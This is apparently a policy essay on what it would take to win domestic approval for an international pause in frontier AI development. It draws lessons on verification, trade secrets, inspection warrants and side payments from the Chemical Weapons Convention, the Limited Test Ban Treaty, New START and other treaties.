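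Anthropic's directors have further protection because it is a public benefit corporation. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Before the listing, the company had also set up a trust to choose a majority of the board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. But directors decide how much weight to give each interest, so their duty to balance them permits a pause without requiring one.

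Listing the shares made it easier for investors to challenge that balance. Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2 per cent of the shares to sue over it, but in a listed one they need only 2 per cent or $20 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day value, 2 per cent was worth $35 billion. Many investment funds could hold $20 million worth, which was about 0.001 per cent. They would probably lose a case against a carefully documented pause, but they could make the board spend time and money defending it.

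OpenAI's board may have a stronger legal basis for pausing. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that on safety and security questions its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests. An investor could still claim that a pause had nothing to do with safety, but that would be hard to argue if the company's own tests had found a serious problem.

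A listed company would probably also have to tell investors if it joined a pause large enough to affect its business. If it then secretly kept training, its executives could face securities fraud claims for saying it had stopped. That risk would give rivals a little more reason to believe the company, but they would still need a way to check how it was using its chips.

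## Verification as a condition of consent and a reason to refuse it

Senators who doubt that China would keep its word want inspections strong enough to catch a hidden training run. But the strongest inspections would also show foreign officials how American companies build their models and what the Pentagon does with its chips. A negotiator who toughens the checks to win over sceptical senators may lose the support of the companies and the armed forces. Softer checks could lose votes in the Senate, as the nuclear test ban did because senators doubted that anyone could detect small explosions.

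Suppose legislators will approve a pause only if the checks have at least an 80 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run while the agreement lasts. Suppose also that companies will block it if the checks have more than a 20 per cent chance of leaking a valuable secret over the same period. Negotiators can choose from three designs.

| Design | Chance of catching a forbidden run | Chance of leaking a secret | Legislators | Companies |
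|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations alone | 30% | 5% | Refuse | Accept |
| Open inspection | 90% | 50% | Accept | Refuse |
| Managed access with chip records | 80% | 15% | Accept | Accept |

Declarations are companies' own reports, which nobody checks. Open inspection lets inspectors go anywhere and read anything. Under managed access, inspection rules let a site hide unrelated secrets while still showing that it complies. In this example, inspectors also get records of where each chip is.

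Managed access narrowly passes both tests. If an intelligence agency told legislators that the real chance of detection was 75 per cent, no design would pass. Nor would any design pass if the armed forces could also block the agreement and would tolerate no more than a 10 per cent risk of a leak. Leak risk also accumulates over time. If each of two independent visits carried a 15 per cent risk, the combined risk would be about 28 per cent (1 − 0.85²), and the companies would refuse. In real disputes nobody knows these numbers, so each side can pick the estimate that suits it.

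### Coe and Vaynman's explanation

States seldom agree to limit arms, even though an agreement could save both sides money they would spend on an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. The paper's model tries to explain why states often refuse inspection.

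In the model, one state might arm secretly while another monitors it. The potential cheat weighs what it could gain against the reward it would lose. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, k is the cost of trying to arm, and λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period. G (shorthand for two terms in the original) is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment. Finally, τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. Leaving out a small discount for time, the state will comply if

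[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if the attempt fails and monitors detect it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

With invented values of 10 for S, 1 for k, 0.25 for λ and 36 for G, cheating brings an expected gain of 8, so deterrence requires at least an 80 per cent chance that the cheat loses the reward of 10. A quarter of attempts succeed and thereby reveal the cheating, so monitoring has to detect about 73 per cent of the others. If G were 24, detecting a third of them would be enough. A ban on nuclear weapons likewise needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none.

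Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to open up, and inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base they are visiting. If they learn too much, the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. The security requirement is that the arming state not open up that far. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements.

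In the model, deals fail because inspections unintentionally reveal more than whether a state is complying. If they revealed only that, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything without risk to the inspected country.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspecting that office thoroughly would have helped his enemies. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. If Chinese generals refused to let inspectors into a military data centre, Washington would have the same trouble telling whether they were hiding a training run or protecting ordinary military secrets.

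Between the world wars, spies could watch battleships under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft needed inspectors because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how little war material the country had in stock.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it couldn't let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. A later proposal gave intrusive access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the INF Treaty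 in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman's paper argues that arms control causes such trouble at home only because inspections strong enough to satisfy one side's hawks usually endanger the other side. That Soviet decision does not fit this claim well, since Moscow accepted inspections partly because its leaders stopped believing their generals, which was a change in domestic politics. Vaynman's later work gives such changes a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty created by leadership transitions or unrest can make arms control possible.

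The model also treats each state as a single actor that cares about its military position. But a company might lobby against a treaty to protect a trade secret that has no effect on the balance of power. The model is therefore a better guide to what the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army would refuse than to what Nvidia or OpenAI would.

AI has most of the features that make the problem severe. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) expect arms control to be hardest when inspectors struggle to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is embedded throughout the armed forces and the economy. The same chips can run a chatbot, a drug company's research and a military targeting system. Inspectors would have to look closely to know which use they were seeing, and in doing so would learn a great deal about all of them.

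### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private factories, because many chemicals that go into weapons also go into ordinary products. One ingredient of mustard gas, for example, is used to make ballpoint pen ink. Companies had reason to fear that inspections would expose their trade secrets, but the American chemical industry supported the treaty.

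The chemical industry helped write the inspection rules while the Reagan and first Bush administrations were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main trade association then tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. According to a White House fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, managed access protects unrelated equipment and information during short-notice challenge inspections. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 companies. About 140 of them would face routine inspections, and over 90 per cent would do little more than complete a two-page form each year.

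Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. The association estimated that these restrictions put $500 million to $600 million a year of American companies' trade at risk. The fact sheet was campaign material, so its figures may be biased in the treaty's favor, but the industry did support it. AI companies would have no such reason to accept inspectors unless an agreement gave them one, perhaps by limiting chip sales to countries outside it.

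Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued both that it was unverifiable and that its inspections would burden business, as Spring (1996) did in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Both complaints can be true, but tougher inspections would address the first while making the second worse. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded in testimony reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996) that no treaty was completely verifiable, but called this one "effectively verifiable".

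The Senate consented to ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions and had also agreed to drop five others that would have prevented ratification. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement the 28 conditions.

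Several conditions concerned detecting violations abroad. The U.S. Senate (1997) noted the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor compliance, and asked for at least four briefings a year. Other conditions protected Americans from the inspectors. No chemical sample could leave the country for analysis, and the government would need a warrant to inspect a site whose owner objected. If an inspector leaked a company's secrets and the international inspectorate didn't waive the inspector's immunity from American courts, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until the matter was resolved.

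74 senators accepted a treaty they knew American intelligence could not monitor well. One reason may be that the United States was giving up very little, since the law already required the army to destroy its chemical weapons. A pause in AI development would require the country to give up much more, so senators would probably want a better chance of catching violations.

The US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* added protections for companies. An owner can refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", which obliges the government to seek a warrant. Inspectors can't look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, so a company needn't worry that a treaty inspection will turn into a different investigation.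 A company that loses secrets can sue the US government for compensation, and once the company has produced enough evidence, the government has to disprove the claim.

These protections seem to have worked for companies. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, reported to Congress on the first seven companies that inspectors visited. The companies had moved unrelated barrels into a storeroom, covered labels on pipes, and put harmless information on control-room screens. Some gave inspectors summaries of production records instead of the raw data. The companies believed they had kept their secrets while satisfying the inspectors. Their cost estimates ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, though they counted different things. The sample is small, and Brock relied on the companies' own accounts, which might be wrong because a company might not know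 that an inspector had memorised something.

Other clauses of the Act protected the government. The president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", a power that remains in the U.S. Code. The Act also wrote into law the ban on sending samples abroad. It exempted many mixtures from reporting by defining a "low concentration" of certain chemicals as anything up to 80 per cent, although American officials and industry had informally agreed with other governments on 30 per cent.

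Smithson's 1999 assessment of the treaty, *Still Rudderless*, found that the chemical industry had not asked for these exemptions. An AI agreement that satisfies companies may therefore not satisfy the politicians who speak for them. Smithson argued that the president's right to refuse challenge inspections cancelled the obligation to accept them. Some officials said the provision was standard wording that no president would use. Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, replied that an exemption nobody meant to use would only invite other countries to copy it.

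Two governments had already told the head of the inspectorate that they would copy the ban on exporting samples. Russia and South Korea repeated, almost word for word, American arguments for limiting the tagging and sampling of weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2002) also recorded supporters' fear that imitation would weaken the treaty. Smithson wrote as a critic and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so her examples show that copying had begun but not how much cheating it allowed. No government had requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest check, by the time Brock testified, and none is publicly known to have done so since.

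### The biological weapons protocol

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, so no text ever reached the Senate. The American negotiator said the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

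The American drug industry had objected to routine visits. Brock reported that companies worried about their trade secrets, their reputations, and the cost. A product sample alone could help a competitor. The industry's trade association had backed the chemical treaty four years earlier, so it wasn't opposed to all international inspections.

Biology also made the inspectors' job harder. A weapons programme can use small equipment that looks like a vaccine maker's, and it can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. Negotiators had tried to reassure companies and defence laboratories by giving host governments much control over what inspectors could see on routine visits. This made the draft less threatening but less useful for finding a weapons programme. In the invented example's terms, the negotiators may have ended up with about 40 per cent detection and a 30 per cent risk of leaks, which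 neither legislators nor companies would accept. American officials were not necessarily contradicting themselves when they called the protocol both too weak and too intrusive.

The drug companies' influence is hard to measure, because the protocol might have failed even with their support. President George W. Bush's administration was sceptical of multilateral arms control in general, and left the ABM Treaty soon afterwards. The government had also been running classified biological defence projects, which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. One was to test a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and inspectors might have mistaken such work for a weapons programme.

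| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What industry did | Helped write the rules and tested them | Objected to routine visits |
| Cost to companies of staying out | Loss of trade | No comparable loss |
| What a sample might reveal | Which chemicals a plant handles | Sometimes the product itself |
| American defence interest | Weapons the army already had to destroy | Secret research it wanted to continue |
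| Outcome | Senate consent, then exemptions | Rejected before signature |

Frontier AI resembles the biological case more closely in most of these respects. Anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the product itself. The armed forces want to continue their AI work, and companies have yet to test inspection rules as chemical manufacturers did. But AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because the largest training runs still need thousands of expensive chips, which are much easier to count than bacteria.

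### The exclusion in the American Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. After inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme, the agency drew up a model Additional Protocol in 1997 that gave it more information and wider access. The United States signed its own version in 1998, and the Senate consented to it in 2004.

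The American version contains a national security exclusion that lets the United States keep inspectors away from activities "of direct national security significance" and any related places or information. The United States decides what qualifies. It can also use managed access at the sites it opens. The Senate required the president to certify, before completing ratification, that agencies had procedures for applying the exclusion and had assessed which sites were vulnerable to spying. The protocol took effect in January 2009.

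The exclusion does little damage to the IAEA's work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors do not need to find out whether it has a weapons programme. The United States joined largely to show other countries, especially those with nuclear industries, that it would accept some of the same burdens. The same exclusion would defeat the purpose of inspecting a country that had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

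A pause agreement would restrict both the United States and China. A senator who proposed copying the American exclusion could truthfully say that it had worked before, but the earlier agreement placed no limit on American weapons.

### What AI inspectors would see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to locate AI chips and find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart both worked at MIRI, which favours a halt and would like verification to be possible. They nevertheless judged that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research. The third column of the table is partly inferred from how each method works.

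| Method | What it would show | What it could expose | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | The site's size, layout and equipment | Usable at once, given access |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Where customers or armed forces keep chips | Needed better protection against tampering |
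| Re-running part of a company's declared work | Whether its records of chip use are honest | Code, data and training methods | Needed a data centre that both sides trust |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train a large model together | Little about the software | Needed minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared | Little, unless someone breaks the security | One design might take under two years |
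| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Hidden projects and banned research | Anything the employee knows | Usable early, with legal protection |

Chip tracking is the least intrusive place to start, and some senators who distrust China already support it. But a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing. To prove that it had not trained a forbidden model, a company would have to account for its chips' working hours and show that too few hours were left over for a large training run. Inspectors could check the account by repeating some of the work and comparing the results. They would need the company's code and data for this, so both governments would have to trust the building where the inspectors worked.

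Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising because it avoids this problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links between them but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But the chips would be much less useful to their owner for lawful work that needed more than 128.

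Chip records can't show that a researcher has found a better training method on paper or a small computer. The MIRI draft restricts some of this research, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Employees know far more than sensors can reveal, so interviewing them is one of the best ways to find a secret project, but it can also easily leak trade secrets. The independent evaluators that Amodei wants inside laboratories pose the same risk.

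Technical progress could make verification harder. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor data centres that would once have been too small to matter. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a dangerous run needs. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, both trends mean that inspections must be more intrusive to give the same chance of detection.

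### Warrants and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, even under a treaty. An AI company could refuse to admit inspectors and make the government go to court.

Routine inspections would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner objected. But they could get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan. An AI agreement could use the same kind of warrant for data centres above a certain size. The government might argue that it needed no warrant at all, since courts allow some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), however, the Court counted only four such industries, including liquor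 sales and mining, and refused to add hotels, so it is doubtful that AI would qualify.

Challenge inspections are a bigger problem. Under the chemical weapons Act, if the owner objects, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. If China accused an American company of hiding a training run but refused to reveal its source, a judge might well find the accusation too weak and deny the warrant. The United States would then be unable to let in inspectors as it had promised. China, whose courts would be unlikely to block an inspection, could call this cheating or demand a similar right to refuse.

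Negotiators could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance what evidence a request must include, such as power records or missing chips. They could also get consent early, perhaps through a law that makes accepting inspections a condition of buying large numbers of advanced chips. However, the chemical weapons Act forbids the government to demand that kind of waiver in exchange for a contract or benefit, and companies would ask for the same protection.

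If Congress made forbidden training a crime, employees being interviewed could invoke the Fifth Amendment and refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A promise not to prosecute would solve this, but some offenders would go unpunished.

Trade secrets have weaker constitutional protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that they can count as property, so the government may have to pay a company if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But the company can't usually stop the government from collecting the information. Compensation may be enough for a chemical plant, but a leak of a frontier model's weights or training methods could cost its developer many billions of dollars, and Congress might hesitate to promise that much. Compensation also wouldn't undo the damage to national security once a foreign government had the information.

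For that reason senators would probably want a rule that no code, weights or training records could leave the country, as they did with chemical samples. The rule would be easy to defend publicly, but it would stop inspectors from re-running American work at a shared site abroad, and China would be unlikely to trust a site in Virginia. Some chips can already run a test inside a sealed part of their memory, so that each side approves the program but neither sees the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing versions of this technology would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

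### Do exemptions leave out the main risk?

Each exemption that makes an agreement easier to approve also gives governments a place to cheat. Suppose that inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run at an ordinary data centre and a 5 per cent chance at an exempt military one, and that a quarter of all chips are exempt. A government that wanted to cheat would choose the military site, so its chance of being caught would be 5 per cent, rather than the roughly 61 per cent it would face if it chose at random among all chips. Legislators who had insisted on an 80 per cent chance of detection would have approved an agreement that fell far short of it.

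An exemption is less dangerous if the exempt sites are too small for a forbidden run. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A military cluster of 1,000 such chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, so almost any useful military exemption would defeat that agreement. The same cluster would need nearly eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁶. A pause that covered only the largest training runs could therefore let each side keep a few thousand chips away from inspectors, provided the pause lasted only a year or two and better algorithms didn't make smaller runs just as dangerous.

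This would work only if each government knew how many chips the other had exempted. Inspectors could count chips as they entered a closed military building and watch the doors afterwards, without learning what the chips did inside. Some officials might refuse to reveal even the total. In 1932 the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, and a general with fewer chips than his rivals believed might have the same worry. But if the exemption hid the number of chips as well as their use, neither side could rule out the secret military project it most feared.

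## Concessions, conditions and exit clauses that win votes

Supporters of an AI agreement have four ways to make it acceptable at home. They can exempt military data centres from inspection, offer an opponent some benefit outside the agreement, let legislators attach conditions to their approval, or make the agreement easier to leave.

| Tool | What it does | Whom it can satisfy | Whom it cannot |
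|---|---|---|---|
| Side payment | Gives an opponent a separate benefit in exchange for support or silence | A department or company that would lose money or capability | A senator who expects the other country to cheat |
| Condition on consent | Obliges the government to do something, or to read the text a certain way | A legislator who accepts the aim but doubts the government will protect the country | Someone who objects to the limit itself |
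| Carve-out | Leaves an activity outside the agreement | Whoever carries out that activity | Anyone who fears that the other side will use the same gap |
| Exit clause | Lets a party leave, or lets the limits lapse | A legislator who fears being stuck with a bad deal | Supporters who want a lasting limit |

Carve-outs and exit clauses are part of the agreement, so the other country has to accept them and can use them too. A president can make a side payment without the other country's consent, and the Senate can attach conditions that bind only the American government. A senator who opposes an agreement for partisan reasons can accept all of these concessions and still vote no.

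### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

President John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but Washington and Moscow couldn't agree how many visits a year inspectors could make to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. Kennedy would have considered five or six, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted at two or three, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In the summer of 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect from a distance. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors.

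The carve-out didn't fully satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued in April that the United States had to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs could have doomed the treaty by testifying against it. They agreed to support it in exchange for four promises, known as safeguards, which Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, reprints:

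1. a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
3. the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
4. better ways to detect Soviet violations.

The Senate's party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that Kennedy put his position in writing. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), Kennedy gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four covered the Chiefs' safeguards. Others conceded almost nothing because they restated existing policy, such as the assurance that the treaty didn't limit the use of nuclear weapons in war or recognise East Germany. The promise on underground testing was a much bigger commitment, because Kennedy undertook to provide whatever equipment, staff and money it needed.

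Dirksen then supported the treaty, and on 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen of the 80 would have had to change sides to defeat it. The treaty was also popular with the public, so nobody can say how many votes the safeguards won. Medalia considers them key because they won Dirksen's support, which brought the support of other senators.

Later presidents tried the same method. In 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, with updated safeguards. Bill Clinton announced six safeguards in 1995 and attached them to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when he sent it to the Senate in 1997. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on that basis. In 1999 the Senate's Democratic leaders proposed an amendment to make the safeguards binding on future presidents. Even Jesse Helms said he had no problem with the safeguards.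 The Senate adopted the amendment without opposition and rejected the treaty the next day.

The main difference was what the weapons laboratories had to give up. The 1963 treaty let them move their tests underground, so more money for testing answered their complaint. Because the 1999 treaty would have banned all test explosions, a promise of better computers did little to satisfy opponents who thought that only explosions could prove a warhead reliable.

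### New START in 2010

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, limiting the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. With all 100 senators voting, the 58 members of the Democratic caucus needed nine Republicans to approve it. Obama's officials concentrated on Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999. Kyl said his position would depend on whether the budget for nuclear weapons was adequate.

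In May the administration promised to add $10 billion over ten years to the budget for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. The arms control analyst Kingston Reif puts the resulting ten-year plan at $85 billion for those facilities and $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. The added $10 billion is a better measure of the first offer than these totals, which overstate the treaty's cost because the United States would have spent much of the money on its arsenal anyway.

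Republicans gained six Senate seats in November. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty before the new members arrived, and a Senate aide remarked that "the price for New START just went up". Obama could have waited, but the next Senate would have been more hostile and the Foreign Relations Committee would have had to approve the treaty again. He decided to look for votes without Kyl.

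Some Republicans worried that Russia would threaten to leave the treaty if the United States improved its missile defences. On 18 December Obama wrote to their leader, Mitch McConnell, supporting all four planned phases of those defences. Supporters defeated every amendment to the treaty's text, since Russia would have had to agree to any change. They accepted four amendments to the Senate's resolution of approval, which did not need Russia's agreement.

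The final resolution, in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and that he would seek full funding for two new weapons facilities. He also had to tell Russia that missile defence would continue. If Congress provided less money than planned, the president had 60 days to report on how to fix the shortfall and whether the treaty still served the national interest, so a shortfall in this side payment could lead to withdrawal.

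The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Three senators were absent, so it needed only 65. Kyl and John McCain voted no, although the Senate had accepted McCain's amendment on missile defence. Mark Kirk, a new Republican senator from Illinois, opposed the treaty over missile defence despite Obama's letter (Congressional Record, 2010). Bob Corker of Tennessee, who had sponsored the amendment with McCain, voted yes and praised "all the things we have done" as a result of the treaty. Obama had aimed many of the concessions at Kyl, but they probably won over undecided Republicans like Corker instead.

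#### The promise Obama could not fully keep

A side payment that takes ten years to deliver depends on people who weren't part of the bargain. In 2011 Congress and Obama agreed to reduce the federal deficit. Obama's 2013 budget request then included about $7.6 billion for the weapons complex, down from the $7.9 billion in his plan. The administration also postponed a $3.7 billion plutonium facility at Los Alamos, one of the two facilities named in the Senate's resolution, for five years, according to Physics Today's *Lab directors, lawmakers worry about delays to weapons program*.

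In a 2012 statement, Representative Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican, called New START's ratification "a package deal" and said Obama was changing its terms. Turner and seven other House Republicans introduced a bill that could have blocked the treaty's implementation. The Arms Control Association reported that Obama's allies replied that the funding cuts were reasonable after the deficit agreement. Corker's reaction mattered more because he had voted for the treaty. *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*, by Collina, quotes him as "very reticent to agree to any treaty with this administration" until the funding changed.

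Obama had missed that year's figure by only about 4 per cent, and the treaty survived. But Corker's threat shows what could happen if Congress promised the Pentagon five years of extra funding for accepting an AI pause, then cut that funding in the second year. The Pentagon's supporters could reasonably demand that the pause end too.

### Can the price defeat the purpose?

Some supporters of arms control object that governments win these votes by agreeing to more weapons. The objection is strongest against the 1963 bargain. The United States carried out 116 underground tests before the treaty and 720 between the treaty and the end of 1992, according to *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran, 1994). In 1971 a Pentagon official said the tests since 1963 had made it possible to build effective versions of two new American missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman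 III. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

But the treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 117 of these in 1962 alone, counting one under water, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. A government study in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths. The bargain worked well as a public health measure but did little to limit the arms race. Without the treaty, the two governments would probably have kept testing underground as well as in the air, so it is wrong to blame the safeguards for all 720 tests.

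One promise to the Joint Chiefs, to stay ready for atmospheric tests, turned out to be temporary. Underground testing proved so useful that President Gerald Ford weakened the commitment in 1976, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on that readiness.

The growth in nuclear spending since 2010 is weaker evidence for the objection. The projected ten-year cost of nuclear forces rose from $494 billion in the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* to $946 billion in its *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025). The newer figure leaves out an 81 per cent cost overrun on the Sentinel missile, as Landay of Reuters reported. Nuclear forces received 3.9 per cent of defence funding in 2014 and are planned to receive 9.1 per cent in 2031.

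The totals are not adjusted for inflation and include daily operations, so they can't be compared directly with Obama's $185 billion. Most of the growth would probably have happened without New START, because the submarines, missiles and bombers were wearing out and senators of both parties wanted to replace them. But the bargain made it harder for Obama, or a Democratic successor, to argue for a smaller programme.

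In return, the United States and Russia met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, but the spending it helped to secure will continue for decades.

A side payment does the most damage when it lets the recipient do more of what the agreement is meant to stop. Money for detecting Soviet tests reinforced the 1963 treaty, but funding weapons tests worked against one of its aims. Supporters of an AI pause would have to make the same distinction when the Pentagon said what it wanted in return for its support.

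### What supporters could offer for an AI pause

The opponents' interests suggest what a package for an AI pause might contain.

| Offer | Whom it might win over | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for defence | The Pentagon and hawkish senators | The Pentagon could train the models that the pause forbids |
| Computing power for safety research | Chip makers, cloud providers and worried researchers | Some safety research also makes models more capable |
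| Compensation for lost business | Chip makers and cloud providers | High cost, and resentment from voters |
| Protection from antitrust suits | Developers that want to slow down together | Little value once a law requires the pause |
| A federal law that overrides state AI laws | Developers and their investors | Loss of senators who defend their states' powers |
| Continued sale of existing models | Developers, cloud providers and customers | Existing models can speed up AI research |

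An exemption for defence computing is the closest equivalent to the 1963 test ban's exemption for underground tests. At 2025 prices, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, excluding buildings and electricity. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. The Pentagon would then have the kind of model that commercial developers were forbidden to build, and the People's Liberation Army would want the same exemption.

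The offer would be safer if the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones, for example because the connections between them were too slow. Inspectors would have to check those connections, which the Pentagon might refuse to allow. Congress could instead pay for things the armed forces want that are unrelated to frontier training, such as better cyber defenses. That would do less to satisfy generals who think larger models will decide the next war.

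Renting idle data centres for safety research would help two opponents of a pause, since cloud providers would keep some of their income and developers could keep their researchers busy. A government agency would have to approve each project, because a method for making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful to its developer. If the agency took the companies' word for what counted as safety research, the pause would have a large loophole.

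Congress has used payments before to get an industry to accept the loss of a valuable privilege. In 2004 it abolished the quotas that had supported tobacco prices and arranged about $10 billion in payments to growers and other quota holders, funded by tobacco manufacturers. An AI company's loss would be harder to estimate, because it depends on what the company's next model would have earned, while quota holders had fixed entitlements that officials could count. If companies expected compensation for cancelled chip orders, they would also have a reason to order more chips before the pause. Paying some of the richest companies in the world could lose the votes of Democrats who campaigned against "AI billionaires", so a promise to buy a fixed amount of computing time would be easier to defend.

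Overriding state laws is a riskier offer, as the 99 to 1 vote of July 2025 shows. A narrower version would stop states from regulating only the training runs covered by the agreement, and would expire when the agreement did. Companies would get one set of rules for those runs, while states could still protect children or workers. But the companies that most want state laws overridden are trying to avoid many other state rules, so the narrow version might not win much support.

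Letting companies keep selling existing models is probably the best offer on the list. It costs the government nothing, preserves the income that pays for chips and staff, and reassures customers that they won't lose tools they use at work. Even the strict MIRI draft allows it. The main weakness is that AI does a growing share of AI research, so negotiators might have to restrict that use but not others.

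None of these offers would persuade a senator who thinks that China would train a model in secret. A condition like the one in New START might. It required the president to certify every year that American intelligence could monitor Russian compliance. Such a condition works only if officials can honestly make the certification. It would also give an intelligence chief or defence secretary who opposed the pause a chance to undermine it by refusing to support the certification.

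### When should the limits end?

Senators who accept a pause in principle may still ask what would end it. Finke looked for an answer in earlier arms control and environmental treaties. Those he surveyed mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave, and none includes a test of success that would end the treaty.

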